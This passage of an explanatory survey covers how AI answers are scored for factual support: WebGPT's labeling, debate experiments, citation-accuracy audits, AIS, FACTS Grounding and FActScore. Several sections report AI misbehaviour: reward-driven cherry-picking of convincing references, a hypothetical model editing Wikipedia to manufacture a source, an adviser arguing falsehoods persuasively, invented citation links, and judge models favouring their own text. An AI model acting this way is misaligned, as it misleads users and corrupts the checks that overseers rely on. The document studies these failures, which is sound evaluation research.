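3. Rate the trustworthiness of any reference the answer relies on.
4. Mark each claim in the answer with its level of support and its relevance to the question.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
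6. Compare the two answers on their unsupported and irrelevant information, on the usefulness of the information at each level of support, and on coherence.
7. Weigh everything up and choose the more useful answer overall.

Each comparison had five options, from "A much better" to "B much better". For the last comparison, labelers were to use their best judgment but follow a rough order of priority. They were to consider unsupported information first, then whether the answer dealt with the core question, then additional helpful information, then coherence and citation errors, and finally irrelevant information, which could rank higher if there was an extreme amount of it.

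The developers used only the rating from step 7 for training, and they merged "much better" with "better". They trained a reward model to predict this rating, treating a tie as half a win for each answer. The reward model scores any single answer, as Hilton's problem requires. But the score measures overall usefulness, and factual support is only one of the things labelers weighed. The developers also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other annotations, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy on new comparisons.

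For most of the project, labelers had to complete all seven steps on only one task in ten. On the rest, they could skip everything except the final rating. Towards the end, the developers removed the flags from step 1 because they felt that labelers overused them, and made the ratings for unsupported information and coherence compulsory on every task. Where a labeler had skipped the annotations, a researcher who disagreed with the final rating couldn't trace the disagreement to a particular claim.

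### Why labelers did no research

The developers gave several reasons for having labelers judge claims only against the cited references. Claims can be technical, subjective or vague, and judging whether a passage supports a claim is much easier than judging whether the claim is true, so labelers should make fewer mistakes. Unambiguous instructions are also easier to write for that task, which should raise agreement between labelers and reduce the number of labels needed. Readers can also follow the references themselves.

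One part of the project did ask people to research claims. To compare WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted answers on Reddit, which rarely cite anything, OpenAI removed WebGPT's references and hired new contractors. Their short instructions told them to use a search engine to check anything that wasn't obvious. The developers considered this comparison less meaningful, partly because judging an answer without references often takes expertise, even with a search engine. The instructions also accepted any answer that had been accurate at some point in the previous ten years. For example, 324 metres was the correct height of the Eiffel Tower until 2022, so it would be accepted until 2032.

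The developers argued that references reduce label noise, but they did not measure agreement with and without them. Later experiments offer some support for the claim about accuracy. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, seeing search results and quoted evidence produced a small but real improvement in individual crowd workers' accuracy on the hardest sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3%.

People also seem to judge sources even when nobody asks them to. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which non-experts assessing an AI system's fact-checks tried to work out how reliable the sources were, even though the researchers had deliberately hidden where the evidence came from. Step 3 at least makes that judgment explicit.

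Judging accuracy is still difficult with this procedure. In its announcement of WebGPT, OpenAI asked what makes a source reliable and which claims are obvious enough to need no support. The labeling instructions included rules for both, but the developers didn't expect everyone to agree with the rules on trustworthiness. They also didn't think WebGPT had learned much of the nuance. In one failure they gave as an example, the largest version relied on a poor source and answered that a wish can come true "by the power of thought".

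### The example passage with two references

Suppose answer A consists of the four claims about the Eiffel Tower, and the model has quoted two sources, both invented for this example. An encyclopedia entry reads, "Built for the 1889 World's Fair, the tower is 330 metres high." A souvenir shop's blog reads, "Gustave Eiffel designed the tower all by himself, and Parisians adored it from day one."

A labeler would rate the encyclopedia as trustworthy and the blog as untrustworthy, then mark the claims roughly like this:

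| Claim | Reference | Support | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is about 330 metres tall | Encyclopedia | Strong | Answers the first half of the question |
| It was built for the 1889 World's Fair | Encyclopedia | Strong | Background |
| Gustave Eiffel designed it alone | Blog | Weak | Answers the second half |
| Parisians loved it from the start | Blog | Weak | Slight |

The claim about Parisians is much easier to judge here than under *Truthful AI*. Nobody has to decide whether "the start" means 1887 or 1889, because the claim's only source is a shop that sells model towers.

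Suppose answer B is one sentence, "It is about 330 metres tall", citing the same encyclopedia. B contains nothing unsupported, but it doesn't name a designer. A labeler who applies the priorities strictly will choose B, because unsupported information comes first. Another may choose A because B answers only half the question, and the instructions allow this, since the order of priorities is only rough. These labelers could mark every claim identically and still give opposite final ratings.

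The rating also depends on which sources the model quotes. If A replaced the blog with a respected newspaper's travel page that calls the tower "the work of one man, Gustave Eiffel", its answer would be the same and the claim would still be false, but most labelers would trust the source. None of the seven steps would lead the labeler to Nouguier and Koechlin. A would have three supported claims and answer both halves of the question, so it would probably win.

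### What the agreement figures cover

OpenAI collected 21,548 comparisons. Each took about ten minutes, for a total of roughly 3,600 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. OpenAI hired generally well-educated contractors by the hour, after a paid trial in which researchers checked their work by hand. Of the 56 people who supplied comparisons or demonstrations of browsing, the five most active produced about half the data. Any habit those five shared, such as trusting newspapers on history, would have strongly affected the reward model.

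To monitor quality, the researchers did about 100 of the comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every labeler. Researchers and labelers agreed 74% of the time, and labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time. If one person chose a winner and the other called a tie, the pair counted as half an agreement. For example, two labelers would have a 73% agreement rate if, out of 100 comparisons, they gave the same verdict on 60, chose opposite winners on 14, and split between a winner and a tie on 26. If errors are random, that rate roughly doubles the number of labels needed.

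These rates measure how often two labelers preferred the same answer, not how often they agreed that a given claim had support, which is the judgment the references were meant to make easier. Agreement about support could be higher, since the labelers in the Eiffel Tower example disagreed only about priorities. It could also be lower, because two people can dispute several minor claims and still prefer the same answer. Recording agreement separately for step 4 would have shown which part of the instructions needed work.

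### References chosen to convince

The developers themselves pointed out a more serious problem, which is that the procedure rewards a model for quoting whatever labelers will find convincing, even if the quotes misrepresent the evidence as a whole. A model that finds five histories crediting the engineers and one travel page crediting Eiffel can quote only the travel page. The labeler never sees the histories, so reading the travel page more carefully won't reveal the omission.

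They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions behind a question. In a small test, they took ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions and wrote a skeptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each. For the moon landing, the neutral question was when it happened, and the affirming one was why the government faked it. Affirming questions seemed to produce inaccurate answers more often, but the sample was too small for a firm conclusion. The models refuted the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and the question's wording had no clear effect on this.

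The developers note that a more capable model with access to web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a convenient source instead of searching for one, and that training would probably reinforce this behavior if the model stumbled on it. WebGPT couldn't do this because it could only send searches and follow existing links.

One-sided answers remain common in newer systems. *DeepTRACE* (2025) audited AI search engines and "deep research" agents, which read many web pages and write long reports with citations. On questions with two sides, both often gave one-sided and very confident answers. The deep research agents were less overconfident but still highly one-sided. The audit doesn't show that rewards for convincing references caused this, but a labeler who sees only such an answer and its references would have the same problem whatever the cause.

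An experiment on COVID-19 claims suggests how badly one-sided evidence can mislead people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged a claim, discussed it with an AI adviser and judged it again. The adviser cited reference sources but argued for a side chosen at random. People ended up right about 84% of the time when it argued for the truth, and about 37% of the time when it argued for the falsehood. In 140 sessions, the adviser argued for the wrong answer to a person who had started with the right one, and the person switched in about half of them. Unlike WebGPT's labelers, these people could question the AI.

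### False claims with respectable sources

Requiring more and better sources would make cherry-picking harder, and Dunn looked for ways this remedy could fail. He took his standards for sources from guides for fact-checkers and reference librarians, Wikipedia's guidelines, and interviews with librarians. He counted major news organizations as credible on current events but less so on science or history. For scientific claims, he looked to specialist encyclopedias and meta-analyses (which combine the results of many studies) in reputable journals.

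Dunn's strictest rule required evaluators to find a further source themselves, which is supposed to catch a model that quotes selectively. The claim that scientists had "conclusively shown" precognition still passed, because an evaluator who searches for "precognition" finds much the same material that the model would cite. When Dunn searched Google, Google Books, Google Scholar and the reference library Credo, most of the top results seemed to support the claim. He suspects that believers use the word more than skeptics do, which would slant the results. Several meta-analyses also report small positive effects.

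The test has obvious limits. Dunn wrote the claims, applied the rules and decided what counted as support, without hiring any labelers. Some labelers might well have rejected the sentence because of the word "conclusively", since a small average effect in disputed experiments is not conclusive proof. Dunn suggests rejecting a claim when it seems to stray from its source, though his tests were more lenient. He also focused on false claims that got through and did not measure how many true claims his rules would block.

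Dunn was looking for a guarantee, which a single counterexample is enough to refute. He had in mind very powerful systems, for which accepting one false claim at the wrong moment could be disastrous. A project that ranks everyday answers needs a failure rate instead. Measuring that rate would take a large set of questions that have clear answers but that some credible sources get wrong. Dunn recommends building such a set, but says that these questions are hard to find.

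### Letting a second model argue back

*WebGPT* proposes debate as a remedy for cherry-picking, with models learning to find evidence both for and against a claim. In the general method, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue opposite sides, and a judge who may know less than either decides who is right. The hope is that lies are easier to expose than to defend. For example, if one model quotes the travel page, its opponent can quote the patent that names the engineers.

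In 2022 Hilton thought AI systems were not yet capable enough for this to be practical. Researchers have since tested it on factual claims with human judges. Rahman and colleagues ran debates alongside the sessions with a single adviser, using 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life.

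| Experiment | Format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 experiment, half of the 68 judges held mainstream views on the disease and half were skeptics. Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. A single adviser also helped the skeptics, and for them the difference between debate and a single adviser was not significant.

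The gain looks larger in the second experiment, but those judges started well below the 50% expected from guessing and finished only a little above it. Each group had about a hundred people or fewer, so the 9-point gap between the two final scores could also be due to chance. Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate together did not improve accuracy further.

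Jain and colleagues tested a format closer to WebGPT's task and got less encouraging results. Crowd workers checking a sentence from a Gemini answer saw two AI fact-checks side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Each came with search results, quotations and reasoning. These workers did no better than unaided ones, and significantly worse than those who saw only search results and quotations. The debate did not reduce workers' accuracy when the AI rater's verdict was wrong, but it also did not improve it when the verdict was right. The researchers suggest that workers may have ignored the debate. Neither side could reply to the other, so the format lacked the rebuttals that are supposed to expose a bad argument.

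*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps explain why the results vary. In the study, one model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, and another criticised the solution but was free to agree with it. The critic improved a weaker AI judge's verdicts in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Judges accepted wrong answers less often, which matters because that mistake does the most harm in training. Almost all of the improvement came from a single critique, and further rounds made no measurable difference.

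Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and a judge can check a program more conclusively than a claim about the 1880s. Still, the result suggests a simple addition to WebGPT's procedure. After step 4, a second model could show the labeler the best contrary source it can find, without a long argument. None of these experiments tested exactly that, but Jain and colleagues' results also suggest that people benefit more from evidence than from advocacy.

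Replacing the human judge with a judge model is riskier. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. But Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and a small Gemma model's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer would have to test each judge model before relying on its verdicts.

Debate doesn't solve Dunn's problem either. In the version he considered, one model keeps challenging the weakest step in the other's argument until only a simple claim remains, which a person then judges. "Scientists have conclusively shown the existence of precognition" is already a simple claim, and both debaters could find respectable sources. The judge would at least learn that the evidence is disputed, but would still have to decide which side to believe.

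### Whether citations support the text

A labeler in WebGPT's procedure could at least be sure that the quotations were real, because the quote command worked only if the text appeared on the page the model had open. Many newer systems write their own links, so a checker must first check whether the page exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the systems it tested invented between 3% and 13% of the web addresses they cited.

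Cited pages often fail to support the sentences that cite them, even when the pages are real. *ALCE* (2023) found that the best models it tested on ELI5 questions lacked complete citation support half the time. The same year, human checkers examined four commercial AI search engines and found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences. About three quarters of the individual citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

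Measurements from 2025 and 2026 vary widely:

| Reported in | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepTRACE* | Citation accuracy of AI search engines and deep research agents | 40–80% |
| *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* | Citation accuracy on a benchmark of 100 research tasks | 78% for OpenAI Deep Research, 94% for Claude with search |
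| The same paper | Citation quality on 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity | 65% for the best system |

These projects used different questions and different tests of support, so the numbers can't be combined into a trend. The best systems have probably improved since 2023, but a reader still can't assume that a citation backs the sentence before it.

The errors are also easy to miss. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and checked separately whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it backed the claim. For the strongest models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but accuracy against the page's content was only 39% to 77%. A labeler who checks only that a link opens a respectable page on the right topic would miss most of these failures.

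Newer systems cite far more than WebGPT did, so checking every citation takes longer. According to *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), reports from Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research contained an average of 111 "effective" citations. At one minute per citation, a labeler would need almost two hours to check a report, while WebGPT's labelers took ten minutes to compare two whole answers. Checking ten citations at random would be quick, and if a fifth of the report's citations were bad, the labeler would find at least one bad citation about 89% of the time. But if only one were bad, such as a travel page cited for the claim that Eiffel worked alone, the labeler would miss it ten times out of eleven.

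## Scoring text only against a supplied document

WebGPT could quote selectively because it chose its own references. Many language models are instead given a document as part of the context. For example, a user may paste in a contract and ask what it requires, or a newspaper's software may supply match statistics to be turned into a report. The procedure then permits only that document as a source.

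Scoring text only against a supplied document removes most disputes about sources. Labelers don't have to rate a website's reliability or search for sources that a model left out, and those with opposite politics use the same evidence. They can still disagree about what a sentence means and how much a reader may infer from the document. The score also measures only whether the document supports the text, so a text can score perfectly by repeating the document's mistakes.

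### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) formally defines this kind of support as Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). In its running example, a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, the user asks how old he was when it came out, and the system answers, "he was 25 years old". No document can support that sentence on its own, because "he" could be anyone.

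The definition therefore starts by making the meaning explicit. An "explicature" is a paraphrase that is true under the same conditions as the original but makes sense without the conversation, such as "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". Let *s* be the sentence, *c* its context (the earlier conversation and the time *t*), *E*(*c*, *s*) the explicature and *P* the source passages. The sentence is attributable if it meets four conditions:

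1. The system supplies *P* along with *s*.
2. *s* has a clear meaning in context, so *E*(*c*, *s*) exists.
3. *E*(*c*, *s*) is a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once the time is known. This excludes questions and commands.
4. A generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *E*(*c*, *s*)".

The last condition leaves some room for judgment. To confirm Harrison's age, a labeler has to calculate it from his date of birth and the album's release date. In another of the paper's examples, a source gives the running times of three films, and the text gives the total running time of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The sum is easy, but the labeler also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy.

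Labelers first see the text and any conversation, without the source, and decide whether they can interpret all of the text. If they can, they see the source and decide whether it supports everything in the text. Rashkin and colleagues hide the source at first because people who can see it tend to fill in gaps in the text.

An output fails if it contains even one unsupported detail. Two sentences of a summary may each match the article but mislead together, for example by reporting events in the wrong order. A labeler who checks sentences one at a time could miss this.

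### How well people agree about support

Nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad tested the method, with five judging each output. Agreement on attribution was fairly high:

| Material | Pairs that agreed on attribution | Alpha for attribution | Alpha for interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 89% | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Answers to questions | 89% | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Replies in conversations about Wikipedia topics | 88% | 0.79 | 0.60 |
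| Descriptions of tables | 92% | 0.74 | 0.84 |

*NewsBench*'s specialists reached an alpha of only 0.39 when they judged whether political claims had support. A fixed source and training probably each account for some of the difference. The Hyderabad team did pilot tasks with written justifications, got feedback from the researchers and then worked through thousands of outputs.

The annotators also shared some habits that can't be seen from their high agreement with each other. Two of the researchers judged 50 summaries and 50 answers and agreed on a verdict for each. Individual annotators matched those verdicts on attribution 86% of the time for summaries and 78% for answers. They matched the verdicts on whether a summary was interpretable no more often than chance. The annotators were generally more lenient than the researchers. For example, they accepted a claim that John Mayer had founded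 a charity, although the document's sentence about the founding called him only "mayer".

The method is fast once people know it. By the end, scoring an answer took about 73 seconds and scoring a summary took about four and a half minutes.

Text written by people often failed the test. Of the interpretable summaries taken from news sites' article highlights, only 54% passed. One of them described the football club Blackpool as bottom of its division, which the article didn't mention. The journalist may have expected sports readers to know the standings. The summary still fails under AIS, even if the statement was true.

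### Errors about the data and errors about the world

Thomson and Reiter (2020) would not have counted that statement as an error. In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, they study software that writes basketball reports from match statistics, and they ask labelers to mark what is false, whether or not the input data covers it.

Suppose the data records that the Memphis Grizzlies played at home but not where, and the report places the game in Memphis. A labeler who checks only the data must mark an error. Under Thomson and Reiter's rule, it is an error only if the team played that home game somewhere else, which is rare. They think this rule is closer to what users want. It is also easier for labelers who know basketball, because they can use any website and don't have to learn what data each system was given. Labelers lose the advantage of a single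 source, but that matters less for basketball, where the results are public and rarely disputed.

Labelers don't rate the report as a whole. They mark each error, assign it to a category and write a correction. In 21 computer-written reports they found 418 errors, about 20 per report:

| Category | Example | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect number | The wrong half-time score | 184 |
| Incorrect name | The wrong arena, opponent or day of the week | 105 |
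| Incorrect word | "Strong" for a poor first half | 80 |
| Context error | Wording that implies a player belongs to the other team | 19 |
| Not checkable | What the players were worried about | 6 |
| Other | | 3 |
| No majority for any category | | 21 |

When a sentence can be corrected in several ways, labelers choose the correction that needs the fewest changes. If a report credits Lou Williams with another player's 30 points and 6 rebounds, they mark one wrong name instead of two wrong numbers. Labelers can still disagree about a sentence like "Gustave Eiffel designed it alone", where one might mark the name and another the word "alone". They would probably label the sentence about Parisians "not checkable".

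Three labelers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marked every report. To qualify, they had to find at least 70% of the known errors in a test report. Of the 18 people who tried, 10 made no effort and 4 failed. Checking a 300-word report cost about $30, and a researcher spent half an hour combining the results.

Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two labelers, was 0.79 for the type of error. The labelers' main weakness was overlooking errors. All three chose the same category for 237 of the 418 errors, but in 117 cases one of them had marked nothing, usually because they had missed a real error. On average, each labeler missed about 9% of the errors. The true rate is probably higher, since an error that two of the three missed would not have reached the final list.

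Thomson and Reiter used the results to test an automatic check that extracts facts from a report and compares them with the data. It found 34% of the wrong numbers and 39% of the wrong names, and it couldn't detect the other categories of error. Earlier papers had reported scores above 90% on this check for the systems they tested.

### FACTS Grounding

Most current benchmarks replace the labelers with judge models. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of 1,719 requests written by people, about half of them kept private. Each request comes with a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and an instruction to use only that document. The model being tested writes a long response, such as a summary or an explanation.

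Three judge models then decide whether the response is eligible, meaning that it addresses the request. If a user asks why revenue fell in the third quarter, a model could reply, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document supports this claim, but the reply doesn't explain why revenue fell. A response counts as inaccurate if all three judges find it ineligible.

Each judge also gives one verdict on whether the whole response is grounded. The response passes if the document or the request supports every claim that needs support, which excludes greetings and opinions. Each judge's score for a model is the share of that model's responses the judge passes, after any disqualifications, and the final score is the average across the judges. The judges don't vote on individual responses, so a judge that is stricter than the others lowers every model's final score.

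An all-or-nothing rule removes the reward for padding that per-claim averages create, but it also favours short responses. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being supported, a response with 4 claims passes 92% of the time and one with 40 claims passes 45% of the time. The eligibility check is meant to limit this bias.

The eligibility check is a weak safeguard. On 450 test responses, the judges matched people's verdicts 67% to 70% of the time, while always giving the more common verdict would have matched 67%. Because all three judges must agree to disqualify a response, the check lowered the models' scores by only 1% to 5%.

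### The example passage against an old guidebook

Suppose the supplied document is an invented guidebook from 1889 that reads, "The tower, 312 metres high, was designed by M. Eiffel alone for the World's Fair of 1889."

| Claim | In reality | Against the guidebook |
|---|---|---|
| It is about 330 metres tall | True | Not supported |
| It was built for the 1889 World's Fair | True | Supported |
| Gustave Eiffel designed it alone | False | Supported |
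| Parisians loved it from the start | Vague | Not supported |

The guidebook supports two of the four claims, but under the all-or-nothing rule the response scores 0. Deleting the sentence about Parisians would not change the score, because the guidebook does not support the correct height, and that alone is enough to fail the response. If the model also changed 330 to 312, the response would score 1, even though two of its three remaining claims would be false.

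FACTS Grounding is designed to work this way. Jacovi and colleagues specify that a model must not bring in outside knowledge, even where it conflicts with the document. This rule suits a user who wants a summary of the guidebook, but it misleads a visitor who wants to know the tower's height. The model could serve both by writing that an 1889 guidebook gives the height as 312 metres, a statement that is both supported by the document and true.

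The AIS definition interprets each sentence at the time of the conversation, which causes difficulty when the supplied document is old. "It is 312 metres tall" is a claim about the present, so a guidebook from 1889 can't strictly support it. Some labelers would reject the sentence for that reason and others would accept it because the number matches, so a procedure that uses old documents needs a rule for these cases.

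The claim about Parisians, by contrast, is easy to score because the guidebook doesn't mention public opinion. Under AIS, though, a strict labeler might find the sentence too vague to interpret and so not check it against the guidebook.

### Choosing the judges

Jacovi and colleagues tested seven prompts on each of three judge models: Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compared the models' verdicts with people's verdicts on about 400 responses and kept the prompt with the best macro F1 for each judge.

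GPT-4o's verdicts depended heavily on the prompt. When asked for one overall verdict, it accepted 94% of the responses that people had found inaccurate and rejected 1% of the accurate ones. When told to check each sentence, quote the text that supported it, and be strict about what counted as support, it accepted 32% of the inaccurate responses and rejected 17% of the accurate ones.

In December 2025, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, introduced a second version with the same requests but only two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. They chose these using 320 other responses labeled by people. The published results give the following error rates, with *J* again standing for Youden's index, the signal that the errors leave:

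| Judge | Version | Inaccurate responses accepted | Accurate responses rejected | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 56% | 5% | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 45% | 11% | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 32% | 17% | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 51% | 17% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 32% | 27% | 0.40 |

The newer judges look no better than the old ones, but the second test set was evidently harder. On that set, the three original models accepted 71% to 85% of the inaccurate responses using a version 1 prompt. These estimates are rough because each test set had fewer than 70 inaccurate responses. They are probably also a little optimistic because the researchers chose the top performers using the same responses.

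Overall accuracy would have been a bad way to choose a judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human raters on 81% of the newer set, compared with 76% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 72% for GPT-5, but it did so by accepting nearly every response in a set where 79% were accurate. Macro F1 penalises a judge for accepting nearly everything.

### Scores on the newer version

Newer models have appeared since Cheng and colleagues published these scores. The last column comes from another part of the suite, in which models answer factual questions without a document or search tool.

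| Model | Grounding, version 2 | Questions answered from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Knowing facts and keeping to a document are different skills. OpenAI's o3 answered slightly more questions from memory than GPT-5 did, but its grounding score was about half of GPT-5's. The best score on version 1 was 83.6%, but the judges have changed, so comparing scores across the two versions doesn't show whether models got better or worse.

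The judges' mistakes also make the percentages hard to interpret. If their error rates on the test set held for every model, a model whose responses were all fully supported by the documents would score only about 78%, and a model with no fully supported responses would still score about 42%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% would then mean that about 89% of its responses were fully supported. But o3 scored below 42%, which should be impossible if those error rates held. Disqualified responses may explain part of this. The judges probably also make different mistakes on different models' writing, in which case a gap of a few points between two models may not reflect a difference in accuracy.

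### People and judge models on the same sentences

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison, using answers from 45 systems submitted to the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations backed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. For each sentence, a person and GPT-4o each read the first passage it cited and chose full, partial or no support. People made almost 11,000 of these judgments.

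On 22 topics, the human judges labeled sentences without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and their labels matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time. Given how often each used the three labels, chance would produce 34% agreement, so kappa is about 0.33. GPT-4o chose "no support" about half as often as the human judges did (18% of sentences versus 35%).

On the other 14 topics, people saw GPT-4o's label first, and agreement rose to 72%. This higher figure is weak evidence that GPT-4o was right, because people defer to a verdict they have already seen, as some annotators did in Huang and colleagues' pilot. The change in topics may also have contributed to the rise, and seeing the label may have helped some people avoid mistakes.

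GPT-4o agreed with human judges much better on whole systems than on single sentences. Thakur and colleagues gave each sentence 1 point for full support, half a point for partial support and 0 for none, then averaged the points for each system. The human and GPT-4o rankings had a Kendall correlation above 0.79, so they put about nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order. A developer could use GPT-4o to choose between two quite different systems, but not to decide whether a single sentence is supported.

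When GPT-4o and the human judges disagreed, the humans were not necessarily right. Another human judge rechecked 537 of the disagreements. On the topics where people had worked unaided, this judge agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time, with the original human 31% of the time and with neither 18% of the time. But this was only one person, who also tended to choose "full support", doing so for half of the sentences. Llama 3.1, a judge model from Meta, agreed with GPT-4o far more consistently. This is weak additional evidence, because both models labeled about half of these sentences "partial support" and probably share some errors.

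People and GPT-4o made different mistakes. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence or confused related terms, such as police and security specialists. People overlooked supporting text in the middle of a passage. They also occasionally labeled a sentence as fully supported when the passage didn't support it at all, and Thakur and colleagues suspect they relied on what they already knew. A labeler who knows that the Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall could make the same mistake with the guidebook.

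Newer judge models may not have closed the gap. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a policy assistant for students. People and GPT-5.4 each scored its answers from 0 to 2. For support from the retrieved text, the average scores were almost identical, at 1.63 and 1.67, but kappa was only 0.40 because many disagreements on individual answers cancelled out in the averages. For correctness, GPT-5.4 gave clearly higher scores than people did, and kappa fell to 0.14. This was one small project and it used a weighted form of kappa, so its figures aren't directly comparable with TREC's. They suggest that a judge model comes closer to people's verdicts when both only have to check answers against a supplied text.

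*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 evaluation again checked each sentence against its cited document and compared automatic labels with human ones.

### Preference for a model's own text

Judge models can also favour their own responses. In the first version of FACTS Grounding, they rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. Averaging the scores of three judges cuts this advantage to about a third for a model that is one of the judges, but models that are not judges still get no such advantage.

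A judge may favour its own work because it recognises it or is told about it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models judge sets of story constraints, which carry no writing style. When the judges weren't told which model had chosen a set, their preference for their own choices disappeared. Their scores rose when a label named the judge as the author and fell when it named another model, whether or not the label was true.

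Hiding authors' names is therefore an easy precaution, but it may not be enough. The sentence-by-sentence prompt in FACTS Grounding doesn't name the author, so labels are unlikely to explain the preference there. The judges may have responded to a familiar style, which Chae and colleagues removed from their test. A judge may also misread a document the same way it did when writing the response, and so accept its own error.

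*Cited but Not Verified* also lists judges' preferences for longer answers and for answers in a certain position. Position can't matter when a judge sees one response at a time, as in FACTS Grounding, but length can. The remedy in *Cited but Not Verified* is to have judges apply specific factual criteria instead of rating overall quality, and to calibrate the judges against human reviews.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) recommends balancing model families on the panel and reporting how much the results depend on which judges are chosen. The published scores for the first version of FACTS Grounding can be used to check this dependence. On the public requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first when it was the judge, third when Gemini 1.5 Pro was, and fourth when GPT-4o was. On the private requests, it ranked third when it was the judge and fifth with either of the others. Many of the gaps between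 models were within the margin of error, so some of these changes in rank could be due to chance. The newer version uses judges from Google and OpenAI only.

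## Splitting text into claims and counting the supported ones

FACTS Grounding gives a response with forty claims a score of 0 whether one claim is unsupported or all forty are. A procedure can distinguish these cases by splitting the text into claims, checking each one separately and reporting factual precision, the share of claims that are supported. This score depends partly on how the procedure splits the text, so two procedures that check facts equally well can score the same text quite differently.

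### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, turned this idea into an algorithm:

1. Split the response into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information.
2. Compare each atomic fact with a chosen knowledge source, such as Wikipedia, and mark it as supported or not.
3. Divide the number of supported facts by the total.

For a response *y* with *n* atomic facts, the score is

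*f*(*y*) = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*,

where *s*ᵢ is 1 if the source supports fact *i* and 0 if it doesn't. A model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts it answers, so a model loses nothing by refusing.

Splitting text into claims helps because sentences often mix supported and unsupported information. In the biographies that Min and colleagues studied, 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed the two. A label such as "partly supported" would leave labelers to decide how much support counts as partial. Failing the whole text for one unsupported detail, as AIS does, would hide the fact that other details were supported.

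The formula assumes that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies checked against Wikipedia because they roughly meet these conditions. The example passage doesn't meet the first two, because people can dispute the claim about Parisians, and the World's Fair counts as much as the designer even though the user asked only about the designer.

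Three systems wrote biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, proposed the atomic facts, one group of freelancers corrected them, and another group labeled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. A biography contained 26 to 41 facts on average and cost $4 to check. Two people labeled each fact in a tenth of the data, and they agreed on 88% to 96% of those facts, depending on which system wrote the biography.

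InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Judging by the published percentages, irrelevant facts count against a system, and PerplexityAI would have scored about 85% without them. Accuracy also fell sharply as the people described became more obscure, from 80% to 16% for ChatGPT.

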